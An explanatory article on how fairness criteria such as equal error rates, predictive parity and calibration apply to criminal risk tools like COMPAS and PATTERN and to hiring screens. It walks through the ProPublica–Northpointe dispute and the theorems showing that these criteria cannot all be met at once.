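# Fairness-constrained algorithms in criminal risk assessment and hiring

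## Risk tools, hiring screens and how their errors are counted

A criminal risk tool uses statistics to score how likely a person is to face a new arrest, receive a new conviction or miss a court date. American judges, prison officials and parole boards use these tools when they decide whom to release and on what terms. A hiring screen is software that scores or ranks job applicants before a person decides whom to interview or hire. Employers use it to narrow a large pool of applicants to a short list. Both make mistakes, which can affect one group more than another, such as Black defendants more than white defendants or women more than men. A fairness constraint limits a measured difference between groups, and a model must meet that limit exactly or within a tolerance.

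A fairness constraint can limit any of several differences between groups, and these limits can conflict. Much of the public argument goes back to 2016, when reporters and the maker of COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, analyzed data on the same Florida defendants and disagreed about whether its scores were biased. To follow that dispute and later ones, it helps to know what information these tools use, who acts on their output, and how analysts count their errors.

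### Risk scores at bail, sentencing and parole

To build a risk tool, developers use past cases with known outcomes to estimate how strongly each fact about a person is associated with the outcome. They then assign points to each fact, and a person's score is the sum of their points. The outcome label is the recorded event that the model learns to predict. For most risk tools it is rearrest, an imperfect stand-in for crime.

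The Laura and John Arnold Foundation developed the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in 2013 for bail decisions, which determine whether and on what conditions a defendant goes free while a case is pending. The full scoring procedure is public. Its nine inputs cover age, the current charge and the person's record, and Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists the points for each. A 22-year-old man arrested for a nonviolent offense who already has a charge pending, one misdemeanor conviction without jail time, and one missed court date last year would get 7 points on the scale for new arrests: 2 for his age, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed date. Those points convert to a score of 5 on a scale of 1 to 6. He would also score 4 on the scale for missing court and get no flag for violence.

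The scores have no effect until a local policy ties release conditions to them. Boone County Adult Court Services' *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix (RCM)* lists people who score 5 for new arrests as 74 percent likely to stay arrest-free, and people who score 4 for missing court as 71 percent likely to appear. The two scores put the 22-year-old on release level 3, which means court reminders and a weekly check-in with county staff. If he had turned 23 before the arrest, he would have had 5 points instead of 7, which would have lowered his new-arrest score to 4 and put him on level 2, with check-ins twice a month. The judge makes the final decision.

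On the Boone County card, defendants with the top score of 6 still have an estimated 70 percent chance of staying arrest-free. "High risk" often means something like this, and judges can easily read more into the label. The Appeal's *Risk Assessment*, an explainer from a criminal justice news site, gives the example of the five-level federal pretrial tool. A judge might assume that level 5 means an 80 to 100 percent chance of trouble, but fewer than 20 percent of people at that level get a new charge. If a judge jails a defendant because of that misreading, the defendant can lose a job and face a greater chance of conviction.

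PSA policies now tie decisions less closely to scores. The earliest sites used a grid that matched each combination of scores and charges to a recommended decision. In 2018, the foundation's successor replaced it with grids that cover only the conditions of release. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA* urges places still using the old grid to drop it, arguing that a score alone should not justify detention.

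Federal prisons tie risk scores more closely to release. The Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) scores each person with a tool called PATTERN at the start of a sentence and again at intervals, though GAO's *Federal Prisons* (2026), an audit for Congress, found that the bureau had missed some of its deadlines. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) lists the points. On the scale that predicts any reoffending by men, being under 26 adds 35 points and the longest criminal histories add 40, while finishing eleven or more prison programs subtracts 12. A total of 39 is low risk and 40 is medium. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit toward early release for every 30 days of programming, and 5 more if they stay at low or minimum risk on both this scale and a separate one for violence. A one-point difference in score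 can therefore change the credit by 5 days for every 30 days of programming.

Louisiana has gone further than any other state with a 2024 law that lets prisoners seek parole only if a tool called TIGER rates them low risk. ProPublica, reporting in 2025 with the local newsroom Verite News, described the case of Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old in a wheelchair who was more than halfway through a 20-year drug sentence. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and kept a clean disciplinary record, but two months before his hearing, officials wrote that his moderate score had made him ineligible. Nothing a prisoner does in prison can change TIGER's inputs, which include work history, age at first arrest and past parole revocations. One of its creators said it was meant to identify which classes or counseling a prisoner needed. In the law's first four and a half months,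 the parole board canceled at least 70 hearings because of risk scores. By ProPublica's later count, paroles fell from 858 in the two years before the governor took office to 185 in the two years after, but the law also required unanimous votes and longer clean records, so the score accounts for only part of that drop.

The use of risk scores in sentencing falls somewhere between their use in bail and under Louisiana's parole rule. The judge sees a score in a report on the defendant and decides how much weight to give it. COMPAS is the best-known tool used this way, although it began as software for managing prison and probation caseloads.

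COMPAS also dominates the research. Atkinson and Casagrande (2026), in *Efficiency vs. Equity*, reviewed 56 studies of American risk tools and found COMPAS in 37 of them, the PSA in 19, and the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, which dates from 1995, in 11. Pretrial tools from Virginia and Colorado appeared in 8 each. These counts are a poor guide to how widely the tools are used. The PSA covers all of Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah, as well as many counties, and Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research was still adding counties to its list in *Implementing the PSA* in 2026. The mathematics behind the tools is mostly old and simple. Atkinson and Casagrande found no court using deep learning or a language model to score risk. The most common method in the studies they reviewed was logistic regression, a standard formula that turns a weighted sum of facts into a probability.

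### From application to interview

Hiring software is more varied than criminal risk tools, and much of it is more complicated. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025) cites one count of more than 250 AI tools sold to personnel departments and reports that the average job posting draws over 100 candidates. The survey divides hiring into sourcing, screening, selection and evaluation.

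Applicants may encounter software at each stage of hiring. During sourcing, one algorithm decides which job seekers see an advertisement, and another extracts skills and experience from CVs and ranks candidates against the job description. During screening, a questionnaire or chatbot may turn away anyone without a driver's license. Some employers ask for a recorded video interview, and a model infers personality or "hireability" from the applicant's words, tone of voice and sometimes face. Others have applicants play games on a phone, and a model compares their play with that of desirable candidates, such as current employees. At the vendor pymetrics, such models leave 41.8 percent of applications "not recommended", according to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), and a hiring manager is unlikely to look at those again. The remaining applicants are interviewed by people. After hiring,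 employers evaluate workers and use records of their performance and turnover to train the next round of screens.

The screen therefore matters most to applicants when it cuts the pool. A recruiter can overrule a high ranking at the interview, but a low ranking tends to end the application because nobody reads it closely enough to notice the error.

### Thresholds and the four kinds of result

Scores fall along a range, but most decisions have only two or three options, so someone has to choose a threshold, the score at which the tool flags a person as high risk or recommends an applicant. Each person whose outcome is known then falls into one of four groups. In risk assessment, a true positive is someone the tool flagged who later reoffended, and a false positive is someone it flagged who did not. A false negative is someone it did not flag who reoffended, and a true negative is someone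 it did not flag who did not reoffend.

Analysts compute several rates from the four counts, and the rates differ in what they divide by.

- The base rate is the share of the whole group that has the outcome.
- Positive predictive value is true positives divided by everyone the tool flagged.
- The false positive rate is false positives divided by everyone who did not reoffend.
- The false negative rate is false negatives divided by everyone who did.

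A risk tool's error rates depend heavily on the threshold used to classify people. The National Institute of Justice followed 35,136 men for three years after their release from federal prison in fiscal year 2019, and 46.8 percent had a new arrest or returned to federal custody, which is the base rate. At a threshold of 40 points, where medium risk begins, the institute's figures give a positive predictive value of 0.68, a false positive rate of 0.29 and a false negative rate of 0.30. At 55 points, where high risk begins, the published counts for the same men and model give a positive predictive value of 0.78 and a false positive rate of 0.10, but the false negative rate doubles to 0.61. The higher threshold wrongly flags fewer men who have no new arrest or return to custody, but it misses more of those who do. No statistical rule determines how many errors of one kind are worth accepting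 to avoid one of the other.

Now suppose there are two groups. The figures below are invented, and chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged as high risk | 500 | 300 |
| True positives | 300 | 180 |
| False positives | 200 | 120 |
| False negatives | 200 | 120 |
| True negatives | 300 | 580 |
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.30 |
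| Positive predictive value | 300/500 = 0.60 | 180/300 = 0.60 |
| False negative rate | 200/500 = 0.40 | 120/300 = 0.40 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 0.40 | 120/700 = 0.17 |

Among flagged defendants, six in ten reoffend in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But among people who do not reoffend, it flags four in ten in Group A and about one in six in Group B. This gap can arise even if the tool does not use group membership. The rate is lower in Group B because that group has fewer false positives (120 against 200) and more people who did not reoffend (700 against 500).

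Real tools produce gaps of this size. Among the men in the federal study, the false positive rate was 0.41 for Black men and 0.19 for white men. Positive predictive value was 0.66 for Black men and 0.72 for white men, and the false negative rates were 0.23 and 0.37. The base rates of recorded reoffending, 50.0 and 43.2 percent, were much closer together than those of Groups A and B, so they cannot explain the whole gap in false positives. PATTERN put 59 percent of Black men above the cutoff, compared with 38 percent of white men, and so flagged a larger share of Black men both among those who reoffended and among those who did not.

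The same table works for hiring if "reoffends" becomes "would do the job well" and "flagged" becomes "recommended". But a flag burdens a defendant, whereas a recommendation benefits an applicant, so the error that hurts applicants is a false negative (a good worker whom the screen turned down) rather than a false positive. An employer never finds out how rejected applicants would have performed, so the numbers of false negatives and true negatives are unknown, and neither error rate can be calculated. Anyone can always count how often the screen recommends each group, here 50 percent and 30 percent. Bail has a milder version of this missing-data problem, since a defendant in jail has no chance to miss court or be arrested on the street.

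### What a constraint adds

A fairness constraint limits how far one of these quantities may differ between groups. A developer might require that false positive rates differ by no more than 0.05. The tool in the table would fail, because its gap is 0.23, and the developer would have to change the model or its thresholds to bring the gap within the limit. If the developer instead required equal positive predictive value, the same tool would pass unchanged.

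Many tools in use have no such limit. The published method for the PSA assigns points to each factor according to how strongly it is related to the outcome, without comparing groups. Race is not one of the nine factors, but leaving it out does not limit how much the results can differ between racial groups.

PATTERN is a less clear case. The First Step Act, the 2018 law behind it, requires the government to reduce any disparities "to the greatest extent possible". This resembles a constraint, but the law doesn't specify how to measure disparity or how much is acceptable. In 2022 the attorney general moved the cut points between risk levels, which reduced the tool's racial impact, but in 2024 the National Institute of Justice was still looking for ways to address the remaining differences.

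## Equal selection rates, equal error rates and calibration

The First Step Act does not specify how to measure disparity, but researchers mostly use one of five criteria. Each is a statement about conditional probability, the chance of one thing given another. Let A be a person's group, R the score, D the decision (D = 1 if the tool flags or recommends the person) and Y the outcome (Y = 1 if the person reoffends, or would do the job well). A vertical bar means "given", so P(D = 1 | A = a) is the share of group a that the tool flags or recommends.

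### Five ways to compare two groups

Equal selection rates, or demographic parity, requires P(D = 1 | A = a) to be the same in every group. The tool in the two-group table flags 50 percent of Group A and 30 percent of Group B, so it fails. Employers can always check this criterion because it doesn't depend on the outcome Y. The four-fifths rule in US employment law is a looser version of it. But Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025) point out in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* that, because the criterion ignores the outcome, even a model that made no mistakes would fail whenever base rates differ. In the table, a perfect tool would flag the 500 people in Group A and the 300 in Group B who go on to reoffend, so its selection rates would be unequal.

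Equal error rates, or equalized odds, compares people who had the same outcome. The false positive rate, P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = a), and the false negative rate, P(D = 0 | Y = 1, A = a), must each be the same across groups. A tool that makes no errors meets this criterion, but the tool in the table does not, because its false positive rates are 0.40 and 0.17.

Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro, who named equalized odds in 2016, also proposed a weaker form called equal opportunity. It requires that, among people with the good outcome, the same share in each group get the good decision. For a hiring screen, P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) must be the same for every group a, so good workers have the same chance of a recommendation whatever their group. If the table described a hiring screen, it would pass, with 60 percent of good workers recommended in both groups. For a risk tool, the good decision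 is not being flagged, so equal opportunity requires equal false positive rates, and the same numbers fail. Not all papers on risk tools make this switch. Wu and colleagues, for instance, equalize false negative rates, so readers need to check which error rate a paper equalizes.

Equal positive predictive value, or predictive parity, requires P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = a) to be the same for every group a. This means that the proportion of flagged people who have the outcome must be equal across groups. The tool in the table meets this requirement, at 0.60 in both groups.

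Calibration within groups extends that idea to every score r, requiring P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) to be the same in each group. A stricter version also requires this probability to equal the score, so that 30 percent of people with a score of 0.30 reoffend. The tool in the table has only two scores, flagged and unflagged. Flagged people reoffend at the same rate in both groups, but among the unflagged, 40 percent of Group A (200 of 500) and 17 percent of Group B (120 of 700) reoffend. Calibration therefore fails even though positive predictive value is equal. Papers sometimes use the name of one criterion for the formula of the other, which matters here because the tool meets only one of them.

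### The debate over job and college tests

Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace these criteria to the years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which outlawed discrimination by most employers and by colleges that take federal money. People soon asked whether standardized tests broke the new law. An early dispute involved Leon Myart, a Black applicant who took a five-minute screening test for a job at Motorola. In 1964, an Illinois examiner found that the company had discriminated because the test took no account of the disadvantages some groups faced. The state supreme court then found that Myart had passed the test, so it declined to rule on whether the test was fair.

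In 1968 T. Anne Cleary, a researcher at the Educational Testing Service, proposed a mathematical definition of test bias. If a college uses one line to predict all students' grades from their test scores, the test is biased against a group whose members consistently earn higher grades than the line predicts. A test is unbiased if the best-fitting line for each group has the same slope and intercept, so that a given score predicts the same grades for everyone. This is close to what researchers now call calibration within groups. Cleary applied her definition to SAT scores and college grades at three state-supported schools, identifying Black students from admissions records, an NAACP list and class photographs, and found little evidence of bias. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned, an error in their favor.

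Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a common line was not enough, because what matters is how a college or employer uses the scores. Thorndike's rule requires the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed, (TP + FP)/(TP + FN), to be equal across groups. If half of one group and 30 percent of another could do a job, an employer who hires 50 of every 100 applicants from the first should hire 30 of every 100 from the second, using different thresholds if necessary. This is a quota based on each group's rate of success, not its share of the population. The tool in the two-group table satisfies the rule exactly, because it flags 500 people in Group A, where 500 reoffend, and 300 in Group B, where 300 do.

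Richard Darlington compared the rival definitions the same year by restating them in terms of correlations. Let g be the correlation between group membership and performance, and v the correlation between test scores and performance. Each definition determines how strongly the scores may correlate with group membership. The last column uses g = 0.2 and v = 0.5.

| Definition | Allowed correlation between group and score | Example |
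|---|---|---|
| Cleary's common line | g / v | 0.4 |
| Thorndike's ratio | g | 0.2 |
| Group affects scores only through performance | g × v | 0.1 |
| No group difference in scores | 0 | 0 |

The third definition resembles equal error rates and the fourth resembles equal selection rates, although Hutchinson and Mitchell note that the match is exact only when the variables are normally distributed. In the example, Cleary's definition allows the test to differ between groups twice as much as performance does, while the third allows only half as much. This gap widens as the test gets worse. With v below 0.2, no test can satisfy Cleary's definition, because the correlation would have to exceed 1. The first three definitions agree only if the test predicts perfectly or if performance is unrelated to group. Thorndike's ratio falls between Cleary's and the third, but Darlington warned that "a compromise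 may end up satisfying nobody."

The other criteria followed quickly. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed the criterion that Hardt and colleagues named equal opportunity in 2016. Robert Linn, also in 1973, described equal positive predictive value without endorsing it, and Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick described equal error rates in 1976. Research then largely stopped. No formula had gained general acceptance, and several of the researchers had concluded that the choice among them depended on values that statistics could not supply. In 2001 Cole wrote that some thirty years of work had not produced an analysis that could show unequivocally whether a test was fair.

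### The dispute over COMPAS

The argument resumed in May 2016, when ProPublica published a story about risk scores in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS had rated Brisha Borden, who is Black, high risk and Vernon Prater, who is white, low risk. By the time the story ran, Borden had no new charges, while Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse and stealing electronics.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* provides evidence of a wider pattern. Through a public records request, the reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in the county in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched names and birth dates to court records through April 1, 2016. In a check of 400 random cases, about 4 percent were mistaken matches. They counted a person as reoffending if the person was arrested again within two years, excluding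 traffic tickets and arrests for failing to appear in court. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated scores of 5 or higher, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as a flag. They also dropped people they had not followed for long enough. The figures below come from their counts of the remaining 7,214 defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
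| Base rate | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Selection rate (share flagged) | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| False positive rate | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| False negative rate | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Share of unflagged people rearrested | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Thorndike's ratio (flagged / rearrested) | 1.14 | 0.88 |

ProPublica's case rested mainly on the error rates. Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants nearly twice as often as white defendants, and among those who were rearrested, it had rated white defendants low risk far more often. The reporters also used a regression and found that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants of the same sex and age group with similar records and the same later outcome. But the regression sorted ages into three broad bands, and age was the strongest predictor of a higher score,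 so age differences within a band could explain part of the gap.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, rejected the charge. Its *Response to ProPublica*, issued under its later name, Equivant, defends the scales on the grounds of "accuracy equity and predictive parity", meaning that the scores were about as accurate for both groups and that flagged defendants in each group were about equally likely to be rearrested. The table supports the second claim. Of the defendants COMPAS flagged, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants were rearrested, and the direction of this small difference is evidence against the idea that COMPAS flagged Black defendants on weaker grounds.

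ProPublica tested the scores for equal error rates, and Northpointe tested the same scores for equal positive predictive value. Ten years later, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the now usual verdict, "Both were right." When base rates differ, as they do here, an imperfect tool cannot meet both standards, as the next section proves. COMPAS also fails equal selection rates by a wide margin. It fails Thorndike's rule too, because it flagged more Black defendants than were rearrested and fewer white defendants than were rearrested. *The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) drew attention to this failure, which had played little part in the argument.

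Northpointe and ProPublica also disagreed about more than the choice of criterion. Northpointe complained that counting medium scores as flags had inflated the false positive rate. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered that Northpointe's own guide said medium scores drew extra attention from supervision agencies. It added that the disparity grew when only high scores counted, with Black defendants who had no new arrest three times as likely as their white counterparts to have been flagged. This was a good answer, but another was mistaken. ProPublica had calculated likelihood ratios, which show how much a flag multiplies the odds of rearrest, and got 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. It concluded that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. But the final odds also depend on the starting odds,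 which were about 1.06 to 1 for Black defendants and 0.65 to 1 for white defendants. Multiplying gives final odds of 1.70 and 1.45, or probabilities of 63 and 59 percent, the same figures as in ProPublica's own table. Flagged Black defendants were therefore slightly more likely to be rearrested, even though a flag was stronger evidence about a white defendant.

The most detailed reply, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), came from Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, three criminal justice researchers, one of whom worked for the federal courts. They objected that Northpointe had built the recidivism scale for people on probation or parole, not for defendants awaiting trial. They also argued that a difference in average scores is not evidence of bias, and that ProPublica had ignored the established standards for testing bias in educational and psychological tests. ProPublica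 answered the first objection by saying that Broward County mainly used the scores before trial, whatever their original purpose.

Flores and colleagues then applied those standards by running Cleary's test on COMPAS. They predicted rearrest from the ten-point score, age and sex for 5,278 Black and white defendants in ProPublica's files, and found that adding race did not significantly change the intercept or slope of the regression line. Among defendants rated low risk, 29 percent of white and 35 percent of Black defendants were rearrested. The figures were 53 and 56 percent for medium risk, and 73 and 75 percent for high risk. The scores were therefore roughly calibrated by race, and where they were off, they understated the risk of Black defendants relative to white ones. This is good evidence against bias in Cleary's sense, but it does not rebut ProPublica's error rates, which come from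 the same data and measure something else.

### A mistake in the Broward County data

All of these analyses used ProPublica's data, which contained an error that nobody reported for three years. ProPublica wanted people it could follow for two years, so it should have dropped everyone scored after April 1, 2014. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that it had dropped only those with no new arrest. Someone scored in October 2014, for example, had at most 18 months of follow-up and was included only if rearrested in that time. The error added 998 people to the file, all of them rearrested, and removing them lowers the overall base rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent.

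The correction changes Northpointe's figures more than ProPublica's. False positive rates do not change, because they count only people with no new arrest and the mistake had added none. False negative rates barely move, since the extra people had about the same mix of scores as the other rearrested defendants, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. Positive predictive value, on which Northpointe relied, falls from 0.63 to 0.55 for Black defendants and from 0.59 to 0.49 for white defendants. The two values are still fairly close, but about half of the white defendants whom COMPAS flagged had no new arrest within two years. The rates that Flores and colleagues gave for each risk level are too high for the same reason.

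Barenstein's corrected figures also imply different values for Thorndike's ratio, about 1.33 for Black defendants and 1.06 for white defendants. In both groups, then, COMPAS flagged more people than were rearrested, though by a much wider margin among Black defendants. The claim that it flagged too few white defendants came from the mistake that Barenstein corrected.

Even a cleaner file would cover only one county over two years, and *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) warns that local police practices may limit what the data show about other places. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) adds that bias in the justice system against Black defendants affects who appears in such data and how officials record their behavior. Researchers still use the file heavily and disagree about it. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) used causal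 methods, which try to isolate the effect of race, and estimated a bias of 12 to 19 percent against Black and Hispanic people in the data. That estimate uses a different definition of bias, so it does not settle the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe.

### Groups within groups

Every criterion so far depends on which groups someone chooses to compare. COMPAS looks roughly calibrated when the groups are Black and white defendants, but not when they are men and women. ProPublica estimated that 61.2 percent of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5 percent of women with the same rating. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, which Broward County did not use. A judge there who read "high risk" the same way for men and women would have overestimated women's risk of reoffending.

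Checking race, sex and age separately can still miss a problem. Suppose 800 people do not reoffend, 100 in each combination of race, sex and age. The invented figures below are the number of people in each group whom a tool wrongly flags.

| | Women under 25 | Women 25 and over | Men under 25 | Men 25 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 40 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| White | 20 | 40 | 40 | 20 |

The tool's false positive rate is 30 percent for Black and white people, for women and men, and for both age groups. It is also 30 percent for every combination of two traits, such as Black women or young women. An auditor who checked only these groups would pass the tool. But its false positive rate is 40 percent for young Black women and 20 percent for young white women, because high and low rates average out within the broader groups.

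Broad averages also mislead in real data, though real data are rarely this neat. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (2021) examined a model that predicts who will pass the bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers. Among people who passed, the model wrongly predicted failure for 0.6 percent of women and 1.7 percent of men, so women seemed to fare better under the model. But the rate for Black women was 3.9 percent, more than double the 1.5 percent for white men. The rate for Black men was 6.5 percent.

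Several research groups have looked for similar patterns in the Broward data. *Fairer and more accurate, but for whom?* (2017) compared COMPAS with a much simpler predictor, the number of prior offenses. Among young men, the gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants was large under COMPAS and almost zero under the simpler predictor. Both predictors were applied to the same men, so a difference in base rates cannot explain why only COMPAS produced a large gap. *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023) looked for gaps in false positive rates that remain after accounting for differences in base rates. It found a bias against younger women that an ordinary comparison of error rates would have missed.

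The obvious remedy, applying the chosen criterion to every subgroup, is hard to carry out because the number of subgroups multiplies with each added trait. Wu and colleagues give the example of a survey with six options for religion, seven for race and twenty for country of origin, which make 840 combinations. If ProPublica's 7,214 defendants were spread evenly among them, each would contain about nine people, too few to estimate an error rate. Chance would create some large gaps between subgroups and hide some real ones.

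Auditors can limit the search to a few traits and correct for the number of comparisons they make. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) did this for every combination of race, sex and age group among 6,781 Broward defendants, looking for false positive rates at least 5 percent above the average. The racial gap that ProPublica had reported was concentrated among younger Black defendants. The audit also flagged nearly every subgroup of people under 25, whatever their race or sex.

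## Why the group criteria conflict

Arithmetic on the counts of true and false positives shows why COMPAS could not have met both ProPublica's standard and Northpointe's.

### One equation for the error rates

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, linked the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR) to the positive predictive value (PPV) and the base rate, p. In a group of N people, pN reoffend. The tool flags a share 1 − FNR of them, which makes pN(1 − FNR) true positives. Each true positive comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. At a PPV of 0.60, for instance, there are 40 false positives for every 60 true ones. Multiplying gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives

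FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the group's odds of reoffending. A developer can change the other two factors by changing the tool, but not the odds. In the two-group table, PPV is 0.60 and FNR is 0.40 in both groups, so only the odds differ, at 1 in Group A and 0.43 in Group B. The false positive rate is therefore 1 × 0.67 × 0.60 = 0.40 in Group A and 0.43 × 0.67 × 0.60 = 0.17 in Group B.

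Equalizing the false positive rates creates a different gap between the groups. If the tool matched Group A's rate by wrongly flagging 40 percent of the people in Group B who do not reoffend, its PPV in Group B would fall from 0.60 to 0.39. If it instead cut Group A's false positive rate to 0.17 and kept PPV at 0.60, it would flag only 214 people in Group A and miss 74 percent of that group's reoffenders.

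The equation also shows that most, but not all, of the COMPAS gap in false positive rates came from base rates. With the same PPV and FNR as white defendants, Black defendants in ProPublica's original counts would have had a false positive rate of about 0.38 instead of 0.45, still 15 percentage points above the white rate.

Chouldechova also calculated how such a gap in false positive rates affects sentences under a simple rule that gives flagged people a longer term. Among people who would not reoffend, the two groups' average sentences differ by the extra time multiplied by the gap. If a flag added 12 months, people in Group A who would not reoffend would serve 2.7 months more on average than their counterparts in Group B.

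### The same conflict in scores

The criteria conflict even when an algorithm gives risk scores and no threshold turns them into flags. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves this for three conditions. The first is the stricter version of calibration within groups. The other two adapt equal error rates to scores by requiring that both groups have the same average score among people who reoffend and the same average score among people who do not. A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal.

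To prove this, let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its members who do not reoffend, and y the average score of those who do. If the score is calibrated, the group's scores add up to the number of its members who reoffend, so its average score equals p. Then (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). With the base rates in the two-group table, x = 1 − y in Group A and x = 0.43 × (1 − y) in Group B. If x and y are the same in both groups, both equations hold only when y = 1 and x = 0. Prediction is then perfect, with a score of 1 for every reoffender and 0 for everyone else.

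When base rates are equal, the two equations become one, and many scores satisfy it. The simplest gives everyone the base rate as a score, which meets all three conditions but doesn't help a judge distinguish higher-risk people from lower-risk ones. The proof does not depend on where the scores come from, so it applies to a judge's own estimates as well as to software.

*On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) showed that a developer who keeps a tool calibrated can equalize only one kind of error across groups. It also showed that any method of doing this is no better than randomizing a share of an existing tool's predictions.

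*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) shows that equal selection rates also conflict with both calibration and equal error rates. A calibrated score has an average equal to the group's base rate, so it cannot have the same distribution in two groups with different base rates. A tool flags a share p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR of a group with base rate p. If error rates are equal, the selection rates of two groups therefore differ by the gap in base rates multiplied by (1 − FNR − FPR). When base rates differ, this product is zero only if the tool flags reoffenders and non-reoffenders at the same rate, which makes it useless.

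Equal PPV alone is easier to combine with equal selection rates. For example, a tool could flag 300 people in each group in the table, with 180 of those flagged in each group reoffending. It would then miss 64 percent of reoffenders in Group A and 40 percent in Group B.

Smola and Smola show more broadly that no finite list of such criteria can certify a tool as fair. Whenever the two groups' data differ, someone can construct another criterion that the tool fails, even if base rates are equal. How much this matters depends on the data. In the COMPAS file, the difference that remained after two mathematically chosen criteria was too small to measure.

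### How accuracy limits the total

The theorems establish that some criterion must fail, but not by how much. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, supply the amount for any score that is calibrated over the whole population, whether or not it is calibrated within each group. They measure two kinds of unfairness. Miscalibration is the difference between groups in how often people with the same score reoffend. Imbalance is the difference between groups in the average score of people with the same outcome. They weight each difference by how many people have that score or outcome and how evenly the groups mix among them. The weighted sums obey

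miscalibration + imbalance = mean squared error × (group's share of reoffenders − group's share of non-reoffenders).

Mean squared error is the average squared difference between a person's score and their outcome, where the outcome is 1 if they reoffend and 0 if they don't. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget".

We can apply this to the two-group table by scoring each person at the reoffending rate of similar people: 0.60 if flagged, 0.40 if unflagged in Group A, and 0.17 if unflagged in Group B. The mean squared error is 0.206. Group A has 500 of the 800 reoffenders (62.5 percent) and 500 of the 1,200 non-reoffenders (41.7 percent), a difference of 0.208. The budget is 0.206 × 0.208, or about 0.043.

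These scores are calibrated within groups, so the whole budget is imbalance. People who do not reoffend have an average score of 0.48 in Group A and 0.24 in Group B. The weight on that gap is 0.146, the product of their share of the population (0.60) and the two groups' shares among them (0.417 and 0.583). The weighted gap is 0.034. Among reoffenders the averages are closer, at 0.52 in Group A and 0.43 in Group B, and that gap contributes the other 0.009. About four-fifths of the imbalance is thus among people who do not reoffend.

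Other scores divide the budget differently. The table compares these scores with two alternatives for the same 2,000 people.

| Scores | Mean squared error | Budget | Miscalibration | Imbalance, non-reoffenders | Imbalance, reoffenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 flagged; 0.40 unflagged A; 0.17 unflagged B | 0.206 | 0.043 | 0 | 0.034 | 0.009 |
| 0.60 flagged; 0.27 unflagged | 0.213 | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.011 | 0 |
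| 0.40 for everyone | 0.240 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0 | 0 |

Giving all unflagged people the same score removes the imbalance among reoffenders and most of it among non-reoffenders. But a score of 0.27 now understates the risk in Group A and overstates it in Group B, and the total rises slightly because the scores are less accurate. Giving everyone the same score removes all imbalance but produces the largest total of the three.

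Accuracy matters because the data fix the covariance between group and outcome, a measure of how far the two vary together. In this example it is 0.05. Elzayn and Goldin's proof splits it into miscalibration, imbalance and a part that the score accounts for by separating reoffenders from other people. The better the score separates them, the more of the covariance it accounts for and the less remains as miscalibration or imbalance. The remainder ranges from zero for a perfect score to the full 0.05 for a constant score.

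Elzayn and Goldin checked the identity on COMPAS data by training four kinds of model with varying numbers of inputs. Total unfairness followed the predicted line as accuracy improved. They also tried bias-reduction methods from two software packages, and those that lowered one measure of unfairness tended to raise another and increase the total. Increasing a model's penalty for imbalance among reoffenders reduced that imbalance but raised miscalibration by more.

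A smaller total does not guarantee that every gap shrinks, because the identity adds net differences, and a gap that favors one group can cancel a gap that favors the other. A more accurate tool could have a smaller total and still treat one set of people worse than before.

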